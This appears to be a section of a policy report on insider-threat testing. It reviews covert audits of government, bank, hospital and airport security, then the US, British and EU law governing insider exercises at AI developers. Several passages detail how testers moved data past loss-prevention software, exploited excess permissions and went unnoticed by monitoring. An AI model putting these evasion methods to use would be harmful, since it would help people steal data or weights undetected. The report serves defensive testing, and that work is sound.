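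Reliability programmes try to identify people who have become a risk since they were hired. In the Energy Department's Human Reliability Program, supervisors and medical staff review people in the most sensitive nuclear jobs every year, and those people also take random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor who is worried about someone can remove them from the work immediately. The number of people removed would be a poor measure of success, because most people with a drinking problem or a troubled marriage would not have stolen uranium.

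The department's broader Insider Threat Program began in 2014. *Nuclear Security* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that it still lacked seven required measures more than eight years later. By then, independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. Responsibility was split between the security office and the counterintelligence office. The department revised its rules in December 2024, and by May 2026 GAO considered five of its seven recommendations implemented and the other two partly addressed. GAO checked whether the programme had the right structure, staff and money, but did not test whether it would catch anyone.

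The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023) examined the part of the programme that assesses possible threats. It made six recommendations, but the public version is redacted.

The IAEA believes that preventive measures such as vetting can reduce the insider threat, but acknowledges that their effect is hard to quantify. This is partly because nuclear thefts are rare. A site with a 5% chance of a theft each year would have a 60% chance of going ten years without one, even if it changed nothing. Ten years without a theft is therefore weak evidence that a new rule worked. Running the same removal test before and after a change would give much better evidence. Nuclear sites may well have done this, but they have not published any results.

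## What have covert tests shown in airports, government agencies and banks?

American auditors publish much more about their covert tests than nuclear regulators do, often including how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded. Most of these testers started as outsiders, such as a visitor with a bag or a hacker on the internet. Their results are still relevant to insider threats, because some of the hackers got in and then had much the same access as an employee. One test began from an ordinary account inside the system.

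### Taking personal data out of a government cloud

In a test described in *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data Stored* (2024), the department's Office of Inspector General spent a week trying to take personal data out of one of the department's cloud systems. The system held sensitive information about tens of thousands of federal employees, and the department classed the system as a high-value asset.

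The department gave the testers a copy of the system with the same data and security controls, so that the test would not disrupt anyone's work. The testers used a computer inside that copy and an account with no special privileges, and installed no extra tools. They generated fictitious records instead of taking real ones. The fictitious records followed the same rules as real ones, so that security software would treat them as genuine.

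The testers then tried more than 100 times to send batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 records to storage they controlled outside the department. The rules of engagement allowed the department to cut off the testers' computer, which would have ended the test. The testers watched the department's security logs and incident records to see whether anyone reacted.

Nobody at the department noticed the testers moving data. Its data loss prevention software, the kind of product that Linwei Ding allegedly got past at Google, blocked nothing and raised no alert. In the last attempt, the testers stopped trying to hide and moved a gigabyte of data to try to trigger an alarm, but again nobody noticed.

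The testers took more than 30 million fictitious records in total. Even 200 batches of 10,000 would be only 2 million, so they presumably took most of the records in that last, undisguised attempt.

The more than 100 failures are less damning than they sound because they all involved the same software on the same system. The software seems to have largely lacked rules for recognising this kind of data, which would have let every attempt succeed for the same reason. The inspector general's first recommendation was to add such rules. Federal standards require regular tests of these controls, and a single attempt could have revealed the problem years earlier, but the department had not run any tests since it moved the system to the cloud.

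One control did work. When the testers imitated an infected computer trying to contact websites that hackers were known to use, government filters blocked all of the dozens of attempts. The filters presumably recognised the addresses, so they would be little help against an employee who sends files to a new account at an ordinary cloud company.

An AI developer could reuse most of this design, with dummy weights in place of the fictitious records, but it should leave the real weights out of the test system. The department's copy contained the real personal data, so for a while someone could have stolen it from either of two places.

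The inspector general also checked whether staff could buy cloud services without the knowledge of the office responsible for security. In a hand-picked sample of eight purchases on government payment cards, staff had failed to register seven. Security staff can't monitor a storage account they don't know exists, whether the employee who opened it was careless or malicious.

The department agreed to all four recommendations about data loss, with target dates between March and December 2024. For two of them, the inspector general will consider the problem fixed only after a successful retest. This is sensible because the inspector general closed all six recommendations from a 2015 evaluation after the department reported what it had done, and later found that the changes had not fully solved two of the problems.

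### After the testers get in

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs longer tests. In early 2023, its testers broke into a large federal organisation's network and stayed for five months before telling the security team, according to CISA (2024). They got in through a web server the organisation had not updated and by tricking an employee into opening a malicious file. From that employee's computer, they could explore the network much as an insider could.

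An ordinary account gave the testers broad access, including to an open shared folder where they found a file of passwords left behind by a former employee. Some were for powerful administrator accounts and hadn't been changed in more than eight years. The testers eventually reached several of the organisation's most sensitive servers, none of which had noticeable extra protection.

The organisation had several chances to catch the testers. A fault in one of their tools produced 8 GB of continuous traffic in one afternoon, which the monitoring software did not flag. Other security software detected several of the tools, but the security team did not always check its alerts as part of its daily routine. After reaching their main goals, the testers imitated less skilled attackers to attract attention.

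CISA describes the testers as undetected throughout these five months, which seems slightly too harsh, because system administrators had noticed odd behaviour on some servers and spent weeks investigating it. The security team didn't know about their investigation. An insider could benefit from the same lack of communication, because the colleagues most likely to notice something strange often work outside the security team.

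Earlier tests may have made the security staff worse at detecting CISA's testers. The staff were used to catching internal red teams that relied on particular techniques, and they missed most of what CISA's testers did differently. The New York Police Department had a similar problem when its random integrity tests became routine.

The testers then spent three months helping the organisation improve. It removed over 30% of its service accounts (accounts used by programs rather than people), changed more than 85% of service account passwords, and began checking for unusual traffic from its servers to the internet. CISA says response times improved measurably but gives no figures.

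The defenders did better in a second test, which lasted about three months at an organisation that runs critical infrastructure. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* reports that the testers sent deceptive emails to 13 people. One person opened the malicious files, but an existing control stopped them from working. The testers then got in through a hidden entry point on a web server, probably left over from someone else's security test. Such a leftover is a good argument for the clean-up that banks require after a TIBER-EU test.

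After CISA told the organisation about the entry point, the organisation's security staff took the website off the public internet, declared an incident a week later, and over several weeks reduced the testers' access to four computers. They also noticed someone using a powerful login key at unusual times and for unusually long periods. Comparing activity with normal behaviour in this way is one of the few methods that could catch an insider who has permission for everything they do.

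The defenders deserve only part of the credit, because they started searching after CISA's warning. The testers had taken control of the main Windows network about two weeks after getting in, and they reached some of the organisation's most sensitive systems. Later, the control team had the defenders stop blocking the testers and only report what they saw, much like the "catch-and-release" arrangement at banks.

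Two of the weaknesses could also have helped an insider. The account that the testers first used on the web server had more rights than it needed, and files belonging to hundreds of users were in shared storage with too little protection. Management had also given low priority to a weakness that its own security team had reported. An exercise might have been more persuasive than the team's report.

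### What British banks keep getting wrong

The Bank of England and other British regulators run CBEST, a programme of tests on live systems that resembles TIBER-EU. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Malicious insiders, state hackers and organised criminals were among the attackers the testers imitated most often.

Many of the weaknesses were in access controls. Some firms gave accounts, including administrator accounts, more access than necessary. Others had weak passwords, or staff who kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Some firms did not properly separate their software development systems from the systems that run the business, so a tester who reached the development systems could do more damage to the business systems.

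Some firms had also tuned their monitoring poorly, which made them less able to spot attacks early, and some were weak at detecting data as it left. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was asking for help, which gave attackers another way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which contributed to the review, notes that the criminal group Scattered Spider has persuaded helpdesk staff to reset passwords.

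The review does not report how many of the 13 tests found each weakness, or whether testers who imitated insiders did better than the others. It counts 469 successful "tactics", or steps taken by the testers, about 36 per test. A higher count doesn't necessarily mean weaker security, because a firm that caught testers after 40 small steps could be safer than one where they took five and went undetected.

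The earlier reviews had similar findings. Financial Institutions News, summarising the 2024 findings, also lists overly permissive access controls. Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* lists weak or poorly enforced rules on identity and access, though it also mentions good practices, such as strong login checks for critical systems and prompt reporting of phishing. Together, the reviews suggest that weak access controls are common in an industry that has faced these tests for more than ten years. They don't show that the same firms failed to fix the same faults, because the firms tested may differ from year to year.

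The Bank of England advises firms to check whether a fix reduces the risk, and to change testing companies between tests. CISA found that defenders had learned to recognise familiar testers, which changing companies should help prevent.

### Guards at federal buildings

GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) describes a simpler kind of test. The Federal Protective Service oversees about 13,000 contract guards, who screen visitors to federal buildings. In 27 tests at 14 of these buildings in 2024, GAO's investigators tried to bring in a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife. The guards found the item in 14 of the 27 tests.

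GAO did not choose the buildings at random, and it made only 27 attempts. Even with a random sample, 14 detections in 27 would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about a third to 70%. The service's own tests are stronger evidence. Guards found the prohibited item in about half of the 488 tests from 2020 to 2023 that GAO analysed. In earlier tests by the service, which GAO reported in 2010, guards found the item in 18 of 53, or 34%. Guards may have improved since then, but the later testers may also have used items that were easier to find.

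These tests cover visitors, so they provide little evidence about employees who misuse their access. They are more useful as a warning about how test results are recorded. GAO had to leave out another 41 of the service's tests for reasons such as a written description that did not support the recorded result. Some similar outcomes appeared as a pass in one record and a fail in another.

The service gave "human factor" as the cause in more than 80% of the cases GAO reviewed. Some of the written descriptions suggested a more specific cause, such as faulty equipment or a guard who found the item but did not tell anyone. Guard companies could also learn little from the label about what to teach. After missing a simulated bomb, some guards received training on explosives and others on screening sensitive areas of the body.

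The service agreed with GAO's recommendations to record test results better, match training to the cause of each failure, and analyse the results regularly. In May 2026 it told GAO in a memo that it would document, analyse and track all its test data, but GAO kept all three recommendations open. The memo did not explain how the service would make its data consistent, accurate and complete, or who would analyse the data and how. The documents the service sent about training covered its own inspectors and gave guard companies no guidance. The House of Representatives had already voted 402–0 for a bill that would require corrective training for guards who fail and a standard process for collecting and analysing test results (Government Executive, 2025).

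### Strangers in hospitals

A year later, GAO ran a test that came closer to the opportunities an insider has. For *Facility Security* (2026), its investigators made unannounced visits to 30 medical facilities run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. At 16 of them, they tried to enter areas closed to the public.

The investigators succeeded at eight, reaching places such as staff offices, storage areas, treatment rooms and a laboratory for drawing blood. Locked doors kept them out at five. Staff stopped and questioned them at only two, after they had already walked in. The investigators made these attempts when they saw an opportunity, so they may have picked the easier doors, but the results still suggest that locks are more reliable than counting on staff to question strangers.

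The investigators also carried a multi-tool with an illegally long blade into all 30 facilities, and nobody found it. Twenty-eight of the facilities had no metal detectors. At one of the other two, the detector was not in use, and at the other, the alarm went off but nobody questioned or searched the investigator.

In 26 tests, an investigator sat in a waiting room for five minutes and appeared to drink vodka from a labelled bottle, which the department's rules forbid. Staff intervened in one test. Police or security guards were nearby in eight of the others, but the results can't show whether they failed to notice or noticed and did not intervene. A company testing whether staff report suspicious behaviour would be equally unable to tell unless it asked them afterwards.

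The department already knew about many of its weaknesses. Its own assessments from late 2022 to March 2025 produced 3,609 recommendations, and for more than 80% of them it had not recorded whether it would act. GAO first told the department in 2018 to bring its policies into line with the federal standard on managing such risks. In June 2026 the department gave GAO a plan, with dates, for meeting the standard, which includes measuring how well its security works by June 2027. GAO marked the related recommendation as implemented, while two others remained open.

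### Airports, where most results are secret

Airport workers have access that passengers do not, and some have misused it. In 2014 prosecutors accused an airline baggage handler in Atlanta of helping to smuggle guns onto passenger flights. GAO reported in 2020 that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees airport security, had no up-to-date strategic plan or performance goals for its insider threat programme. Without goals, the TSA would struggle to tell whether the programme was working.

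The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) has covertly tested access to secure airport areas at least twice since 2010. The public summary of *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Secured Airport Areas* (2012) gives no numbers. In later testimony, DHS OIG (2015) said that the weaknesses it had found could have given people without clearance unaccompanied access to aircraft and checked baggage.

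DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Airport Secure Areas* (2019) again found weaknesses at various access points and in the procedures for controlling them. Its six recommendations covered procedures, new technology, good industry practice, and training. The details are classified or restricted, so the public cannot tell how often testers got through.

*Airport Access Control*, an audit from when the Federal Aviation Administration oversaw airport security, tested several major airports. It found that airports and airlines had failed to keep unauthorised people out of secure areas, and that employees and the agency were also responsible.

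These tests check whether someone without permission can enter a secure area. They might not catch an authorized baggage handler who brings in a gun. DHS OIG's better-known 2015 tests of passenger checkpoints, and those described by DHS OIG (2017), are even less relevant to insider threats because the testers posed as passengers.

A warning to staff also spoiled a covert test at airports in 2006. Some airport security directors realised that someone was running undercover tests and told the TSA, whose officials sent field staff a message describing the testers' methods and one of the testers, Defense Daily reported. The message revealed that this was a test, which gave staff elsewhere a chance to prepare. Warning colleagues about people with fake identity cards would, however, have been a good response to a real threat. Guards at Y-12 had a similar chance to prepare because they saw simulations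 of the mock attacks beforehand.

Findings do little good if too much secrecy keeps them from the people who would have to fix the problem. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the department had limited access to a key finding from more recent red-team tests to 13 people across the government. The auditors were still waiting for a formal decision on whether the TSA agreed with the findings and what it would do about them.

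### Which weaknesses recur?

| Sector and tester | Starting access | Attempts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government cloud, Interior Department OIG | Ordinary account inside a copy of the system | More than 100 in a week | None blocked or noticed | Nobody had tested the software meant to stop data leaving |
| Federal organisation, CISA | None at first, then an employee's computer | One test, five months before disclosure | Control of the main network and access to sensitive servers | Old passwords, broad access and unread alerts |
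| Critical infrastructure, CISA | None at first, then a web server account | One test of about three months | Control of the main network, though defenders later removed much of the access | Excess rights and slow response |
| British financial firms, Bank of England | Varied, including insider scenarios | 13 tests | No success rate published | Permissions, passwords and monitoring |
| Federal buildings, GAO | Visitor | 27 | Guards found 14 items | Unclear, because the service records causes poorly |
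| Veterans' medical facilities, GAO | Visitor | 16 attempts to enter closed areas | Eight succeeded | Unlocked doors and few challenges from staff |
| Airport secure areas, DHS OIG | Not public | Not public | Weaknesses found | Access points and procedures |

Excess permissions are the most widely reported weakness. They appear in both CISA tests and in the British reviews for 2024 and 2025. The Interior Department test provides no evidence on this point because its testers succeeded using an ordinary account.

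Tests also found weak monitoring of outbound data at several organisations. The Interior Department missed a gigabyte of personal records, the first organisation that CISA tested missed 8 GB of unusual traffic, and some British firms were poor at detecting data theft. These organisations use different systems, so a fault in one product is unlikely to explain all three findings.

The evidence on ignored alerts is more anecdotal and does not show how often staff ignore them. In one CISA test, staff did not always review alerts. Staff at one hospital did nothing when a metal detector went off, and guards at Y-12 ignored fence alarms in 2012.

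The only public count of how often staff challenge strangers comes from the veterans' facilities, and hospitals are unusually open places. The airport tests might provide better evidence if their results were public. The finding about helpdesks comes only from the British tests, though real criminals exploited the same weakness in the Scattered Spider attacks.

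## What does the law allow?

A private AI developer doesn't have the legal right to inspect that government auditors have when they test airports and agencies, so it needs to consent to the exercise itself and get consent from anyone else whose computers, buildings or conversations the exercise involves. No American or British statute deals specifically with insider exercises at AI companies. The rules come from laws on hacking, eavesdropping, employment and exports, which courts have rarely had to apply to such tests.

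### Who can authorise the test?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Victims can also sue. A company can authorise access to its own computers, so the main question is how far its permission extends.

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000. The request was an FBI sting, and the man who paid him was working with the bureau. Police rules allowed Van Buren to use the database only for police work. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and held by six votes to three that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to open the database and his bad motive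 did not change that.

The Court left open whether a written policy can put a computer system off limits under the CFAA or whether that takes a technical barrier, such as a password. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia took the narrower view in *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, holding that employees with legitimate access do not violate the CFAA by breaking their employer's computer-use policy unless there is evidence of "code-based hacking", according to Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025). One of the two employees in the case had logged in with the other's password, at that colleague's request. Employers can still sue over such conduct for breach of contract, fraud or negligence, according to IPWatchdog's *Third Circuit Narrows Scope of CFAA and DTSA Claims Against Former Employees* (2025).

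That decision does not bind courts in California, where the regional appeals court has been stricter about borrowed passwords. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), it upheld the conviction of a former recruiter whose associates had used a current employee's password after the firm cancelled their access. The employee had agreed to this, but the court held that only the firm could give permission.

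California's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502, goes further. It covers people who knowingly access a computer and take or copy data without permission, and in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) the same appeals court held that this includes people with a valid password. The law exempts acts reasonably necessary to an employee's work assignment, which should protect an engineer who can prove that the company asked them to simulate a theft.

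A tester who opens a folder their account already has access to runs little risk under federal law. But to try a colleague's password, or to copy files in California, the tester needs explicit permission from someone with authority over those systems. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but this policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits.

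Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter on insiders than the CFAA. In *Allison* (1999), an American Express analyst had opened customer accounts outside her assigned work. The House of Lords held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. A tester in Britain should therefore have an authorisation that lists the data as well as the systems. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish access "without right", but its preamble exempts people whom a company has assigned to test its security.

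### The testers who went to jail

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire Labs to test its computers and buildings. Two of the firm's employees, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, had permission to test five sites and a specific request to try getting in after hours. At one building, a state trooper found them, checked their authorisation and let them carry on, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026).

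On 11 September, De Mercurio and Wynn entered the Dallas County Courthouse at night and set off the alarm. They say six officers confirmed who had hired them and told them they were free to go. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and sent them to jail. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) reported charges of third-degree burglary and possessing burglary tools, and KrebsOnSecurity reported bail of $100,000. De Mercurio and Wynn say the magistrate later attested that she would probably have released them if she had known the state had hired them.

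Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass, then dropped the case on 30 January 2020. The two men sued the county and the sheriff. On 21 January 2026 they agreed to settle for $600,000, according to their lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. Diaz blames a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts. He also says that the Judicial Branch did its best to distance itself from the testers after the arrest, and that it was legally immune from being sued for doing so.

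These accounts come from one side, and the settlement did not decide whether the state could authorise a break-in at a county courthouse. Still, the testers' paperwork seems to have satisfied a trooper and six other officers, but not the sheriff, who arrived later. A signed letter makes an arrest less likely but cannot rule one out. De Mercurio and Wynn say that Iowa then restricted this kind of testing, so one badly handled arrest may also have prevented tests at other public bodies.

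An AI developer can reduce the risk by having the building's owner also sign the letter and by making sure someone answers the phone overnight. The developer should also promise in the contract to confirm the authorisation to police and prosecutors immediately, and to pay for the testers' lawyers. The client's silence after the sheriff made the arrest probably made things worse.

### Landlords, cloud providers and partners

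An AI developer that rents part of an office tower can let a tester try the doors on its own floors, but the lobby, the loading dock and the room where the building's network cables come in may belong to the landlord. The guards may also work for the landlord. If a guard has never heard of the developer's control team, a tester caught in the loading dock is in much the same position as De Mercurio and Wynn.

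Cloud computing raises a similar problem because the large providers' published rules let customers test their own accounts, within limits, but not the provider's underlying systems or other customers' data. A developer that keeps its model weights in a provider's data centre can therefore test whether its own engineers could copy them, but not whether the provider's engineers could, even though some of those engineers may effectively be insiders. The developer would have to negotiate for such a test in the contract, or ask the provider to run one and share the results.

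A developer controls what access a contractor's staff have to its systems, but the contractor employs them and may owe them duties under its own policies or a union agreement. It makes sense to get the contractor's consent before deceiving its staff, even if this means one more person knows about the test.

### May testers deceive, record or watch staff?

American law does not generally forbid lying to employees. A tester can claim to have forgotten a badge, but pretending to be a federal officer to obtain something is a crime. California also makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online to harm, threaten or defraud someone, so it is safer for a tester to pose as an invented colleague than as a real one. A lie that causes severe distress, such as a fake threat to someone's family, could lead to a lawsuit.

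Recording is more tightly controlled. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows someone to record a conversation if they take part in it or if one participant agrees. A recorder hidden in a meeting room captures conversations among people who have not agreed, so a tester who imitated the alleged bugging at OpenAI could commit a federal crime unless the device was unable to record.

Under California Penal Code section 632, recording a confidential conversation requires the consent of everyone in it. A tester who poses as a recruiter and secretly records a meeting with an engineer in San Francisco could break this rule, even though the tester took part in the conversation. People recorded unlawfully can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the rule to calls that a firm recorded in Georgia, so moving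 the tester to another state does not avoid it. The tester can write notes after the meeting instead.

Whether hidden cameras without sound are legal depends more on the circumstances. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home had hidden a camera in an office to find out who was viewing pornography there at night. The court held that this intruded on the privacy of the two women who worked there by day. But they lost, partly because the home aimed the camera narrowly, switched it on only at night and never recorded them. California bans recording employees in toilets and changing rooms without a court order.

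The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie-detector test. It covers polygraphs and voice-stress analysers, but not written integrity questionnaires. One exception lets an employer investigating a theft or similar loss request a polygraph from an employee it reasonably suspects. In an insider exercise nobody has stolen anything, so this exception probably does not apply. The investigators don't know the theft is simulated, so the control team has to step in before the investigators ask an innocent engineer to take a polygraph.

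The National Labor Relations Act forbids employers from spying on employees who organise, or giving the impression of doing so, whether or not the workplace has a union. If a tester joins a private chat where engineers compare their pay, the company may have broken the law even if the tester was only looking for confidential files. A company with a union may also have to bargain with it before installing hidden cameras.

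Britain's data-protection regulator published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The regulator expects employers to tell workers about monitoring, have a lawful basis for it, and assess the privacy risks beforehand if it is likely to be intrusive. Employers should monitor workers covertly only in exceptional cases, such as to detect suspected crime or gross misconduct, and with senior management's approval. An exercise that records only what the tester did will meet these conditions more easily than one that records how each colleague reacted.

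The European Court of Human Rights has decided two leading cases on monitoring staff. They apply in Britain as well as the EU, although they directly bind governments and courts, not private employers.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's private messages to his fiancée and brother on a work account and dismissed him for using the account privately. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had not protected his privacy, partly because they never established whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages. It said national courts should also consider how intrusive the monitoring was, whether the employer had a legitimate reason for it, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

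In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager found losses of more than €80,000 over five months and hid cameras over the tills for ten days. The Court accepted this because the manager reasonably suspected serious misconduct and the losses were large, but it warned that the slightest suspicion would not be enough.

A random insider exercise starts with no suspicion of anyone, so *López Ribalda* gives it little support. The company would do better to follow *Bărbulescu* by telling staff that such exercises happen and using only the logs and visible cameras they already know about.

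In Germany, employees can elect a works council. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. Section 94 also requires the council's agreement for staff questionnaires, which would include integrity questionnaires. But in 2000 the Federal Labour Court held that a bank did not need its council's agreement for anonymous tests of counter service, because nobody could link the results to particular employees or groups. An exercise that reports only totals might also be exempt, though one that relies on new monitoring software probably would not be. The company can negotiate a general agreement about exercises with the council in advance without disclosing their dates.

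### May a company punish an employee who fails?

People who fail a staged temptation often call it entrapment. In American criminal law, entrapment is a defence against the government. Under *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), federal prosecutors have to show that the defendant was disposed to commit the crime before government agents suggested it. Under *People v. Barraza* (1979), California courts instead ask whether the police's conduct was likely to make a normally law-abiding person commit the offence.

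The entrapment defence exists because the state should not induce people to commit crimes and then punish them for it. A private employer can't imprison anyone, so a dismissed employee has no entrapment defence. This changes if the company runs the test on behalf of the police, because it may then count as their agent. English courts don't treat entrapment as a defence, but under *R v Looseley* (2001) they can halt a prosecution if the police went beyond offering an ordinary opportunity to break the law.

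Employment law gives some staff more protection. Most Californian employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not forbid, and failing a test is not a forbidden reason. If an employee's contract requires good cause, *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998) requires the employer to have reached its conclusion honestly, after an appropriate investigation and for reasons that are not arbitrary. A company that created the temptation might struggle to show this if the employee never had a chance to explain. The company could also face a defamation claim if it tells others that the employee is a thief.

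In Britain, most employees can claim unfair dismissal after two years in the job, which is due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027. Since *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), tribunals have asked whether the employer genuinely believed the employee had committed misconduct, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. They also ask whether dismissal was a reasonable response. Dismissing an engineer for holding a door open for a tester with a convincing story would be hard to defend, because that is an ordinary mistake. Every British employment contract also includes an implied duty of mutual trust and confidence, and an employee who resigns because of an especially cruel test could argue that the employer breached it.

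German law generally requires a valid reason for dismissing someone after six months at a workplace with more than ten employees. If there is a works council, the employer must also consult it before each dismissal, so the council will soon learn of any secret test that leads to one.

The simplest solution is for the company to promise in writing that nobody will be disciplined for failing the test. The promise should not cover genuine misconduct that a tester discovers, such as an engineer selling files. That needs a separate investigation, and the company should decide before the test who will run it.

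### May a company single out some staff?

It would probably be illegal for an AI developer to test mainly Chinese and Saudi employees on the grounds that Linwei Ding is Chinese and Abdulrahman Alfozan is Saudi. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by national origin, and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act has a similar rule.

It is unclear whether a secret test that leads to no discipline harms an employee enough to support a claim. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee needs to show only "some harm" to the terms or conditions of the job. Extra monitoring might meet that standard, and a dismissal would.

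Different rules apply to citizenship. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) that Title VII does not forbid discrimination by citizenship. But the Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers to discriminate on that basis in hiring and firing against citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, unless another law or a government contract requires it. Courts disagree about whether an 1866 civil rights law, now section 1981, protects other non-citizens from such discrimination by private companies. In *Rajaram v. Meta* (2024), the appeals court that covers California held that section 1981 also protects American citizens from discrimination in favor of visa holders.

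Export rules give a company a legitimate reason to consider nationality, but a narrower one than many managers assume, because the rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Department of Justice found that the company's export checks had placed unnecessary demands on permanent residents.

A company can instead choose people based on what they can access. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes a similar approach to background checks, with a light check for most staff and the most rigorous one for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. For people in between, such as those who run tests on dangerous capabilities, the article proposes a test from arms export rules, based on regular travel to certain countries, continuing contacts there and financial ties. Nationality alone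 is not disqualifying under those rules. Even this approach could fall more heavily on immigrants, who have more family abroad, so a lawyer should review who is chosen.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires an employer that pays an outside firm for a report on someone's character to tell that person, get written permission, and let them ask for a copy. Just Security cites Senate testimony that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not share a counterintelligence assessment with a job candidate. An outside red team that names the engineers it found easiest to manipulate might be producing a report covered by the act. No court seems to have decided this, but reporting only totals should avoid the problem.

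Britain's Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race, so it protects more people than Title VII does. The EU's race equality directive doesn't cover unequal treatment based on nationality, but separate rules protect EU citizens who work in another member state.

### What if the tester reaches the real asset?

Dummy weights reduce both legal and practical risk, but a tester with an engineer's account may still come across the real weights. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's 2016 trade-secrets directive both protect information only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Letting a tester see a secret under a strict confidentiality agreement should not endanger this protection.

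The test report could be a bigger problem. If it shows that anyone could copy the weights and the company does nothing for a year, a thief's lawyers can argue that the company did not take reasonable measures to protect them. Hiring the testers through a law firm does not guarantee that the report stays private. In 2020, a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. A company should run the exercise only if it intends to fix the weaknesses found.

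American export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a company in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign national, that counts as an export to the person's home country, as Just Security explains. Letting a German tester read a controlled file in San Francisco could therefore be a "deemed export" to Germany. The rules on whether this applies to AI models changed more than once in 2026.

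On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order also covered access by foreign nationals inside the United States (known as "deemed exports"), including Anthropic's own employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). According to Lawfare, the department can impose such a requirement on one company immediately by letter, without the usual public consultation. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, including those on deemed exports.

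As of early December 2026, the export control list has no entry specifically for AI model weights. A new rule removed the previous classification on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That classification came from a January 2025 regulation that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as never enforced.

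A foreign tester's access can still raise export-control problems. Just Security argues that a model's outputs can themselves be controlled technology, for example if someone tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon. The Commerce Department could also send another letter about a different model at any time, though its power to do so is in doubt. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued over the June order (Mayer Brown, 2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the department itself has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

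If that reading is right, a tester who shows that a folder would open, but reads nothing inside, has released nothing. Stopping there is sensible in any case. The company should also check which export controls apply in the week of the test and keep foreign testers away from anything that needs a licence. It should exclude people only where the law requires it, because a blanket "citizens only" rule could itself be discriminatory. British and EU export controls mostly concern sending technology abroad and have no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule.

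The developer may also have promised a customer by contract that only certain staff will see its data, or promised a chip supplier that nobody outside one team will see its designs. If a tester in Europe goes beyond the agreed scope and opens personal data, the company may have to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours. Contracts with testing firms often cap the firm's liability, and no realistic cap would cover the loss of a frontier model's weights, so the developer can't treat that liability as a safeguard.

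### Why the test must leave whistleblowers alone

A security team may be unable to tell a person copying internal documents for a regulator from a spy, but the law treats them very differently. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. California's Labor Code section 1102.5 forbids retaliation against employees who report suspected violations, or whom the employer believes may report them. Since January 2026, SB 53 has added protection for staff at frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers.

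A tester might pose as a government investigator and ask engineers whether the company is hiding a safety problem. An engineer who answers honestly would fail the exercise, even though the law may protect that answer. Colleagues who hear about this may hesitate to talk to a real investigator. The Securities and Exchange Commission bans any action that impedes people from reporting possible securities violations to it, so a company whose test had this effect could have trouble defending itself.

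Testers can also learn about whistleblowing by accident. A tester using an engineer's account might open a folder of complaints, or an employee might tell a tester posing as a friendly researcher that they have written to a regulator. The company's knowledge of the report could then cast doubt on every later decision about the whistleblower. If the company dismissed them for poor work six months later, it would have to prove that the report played no part.

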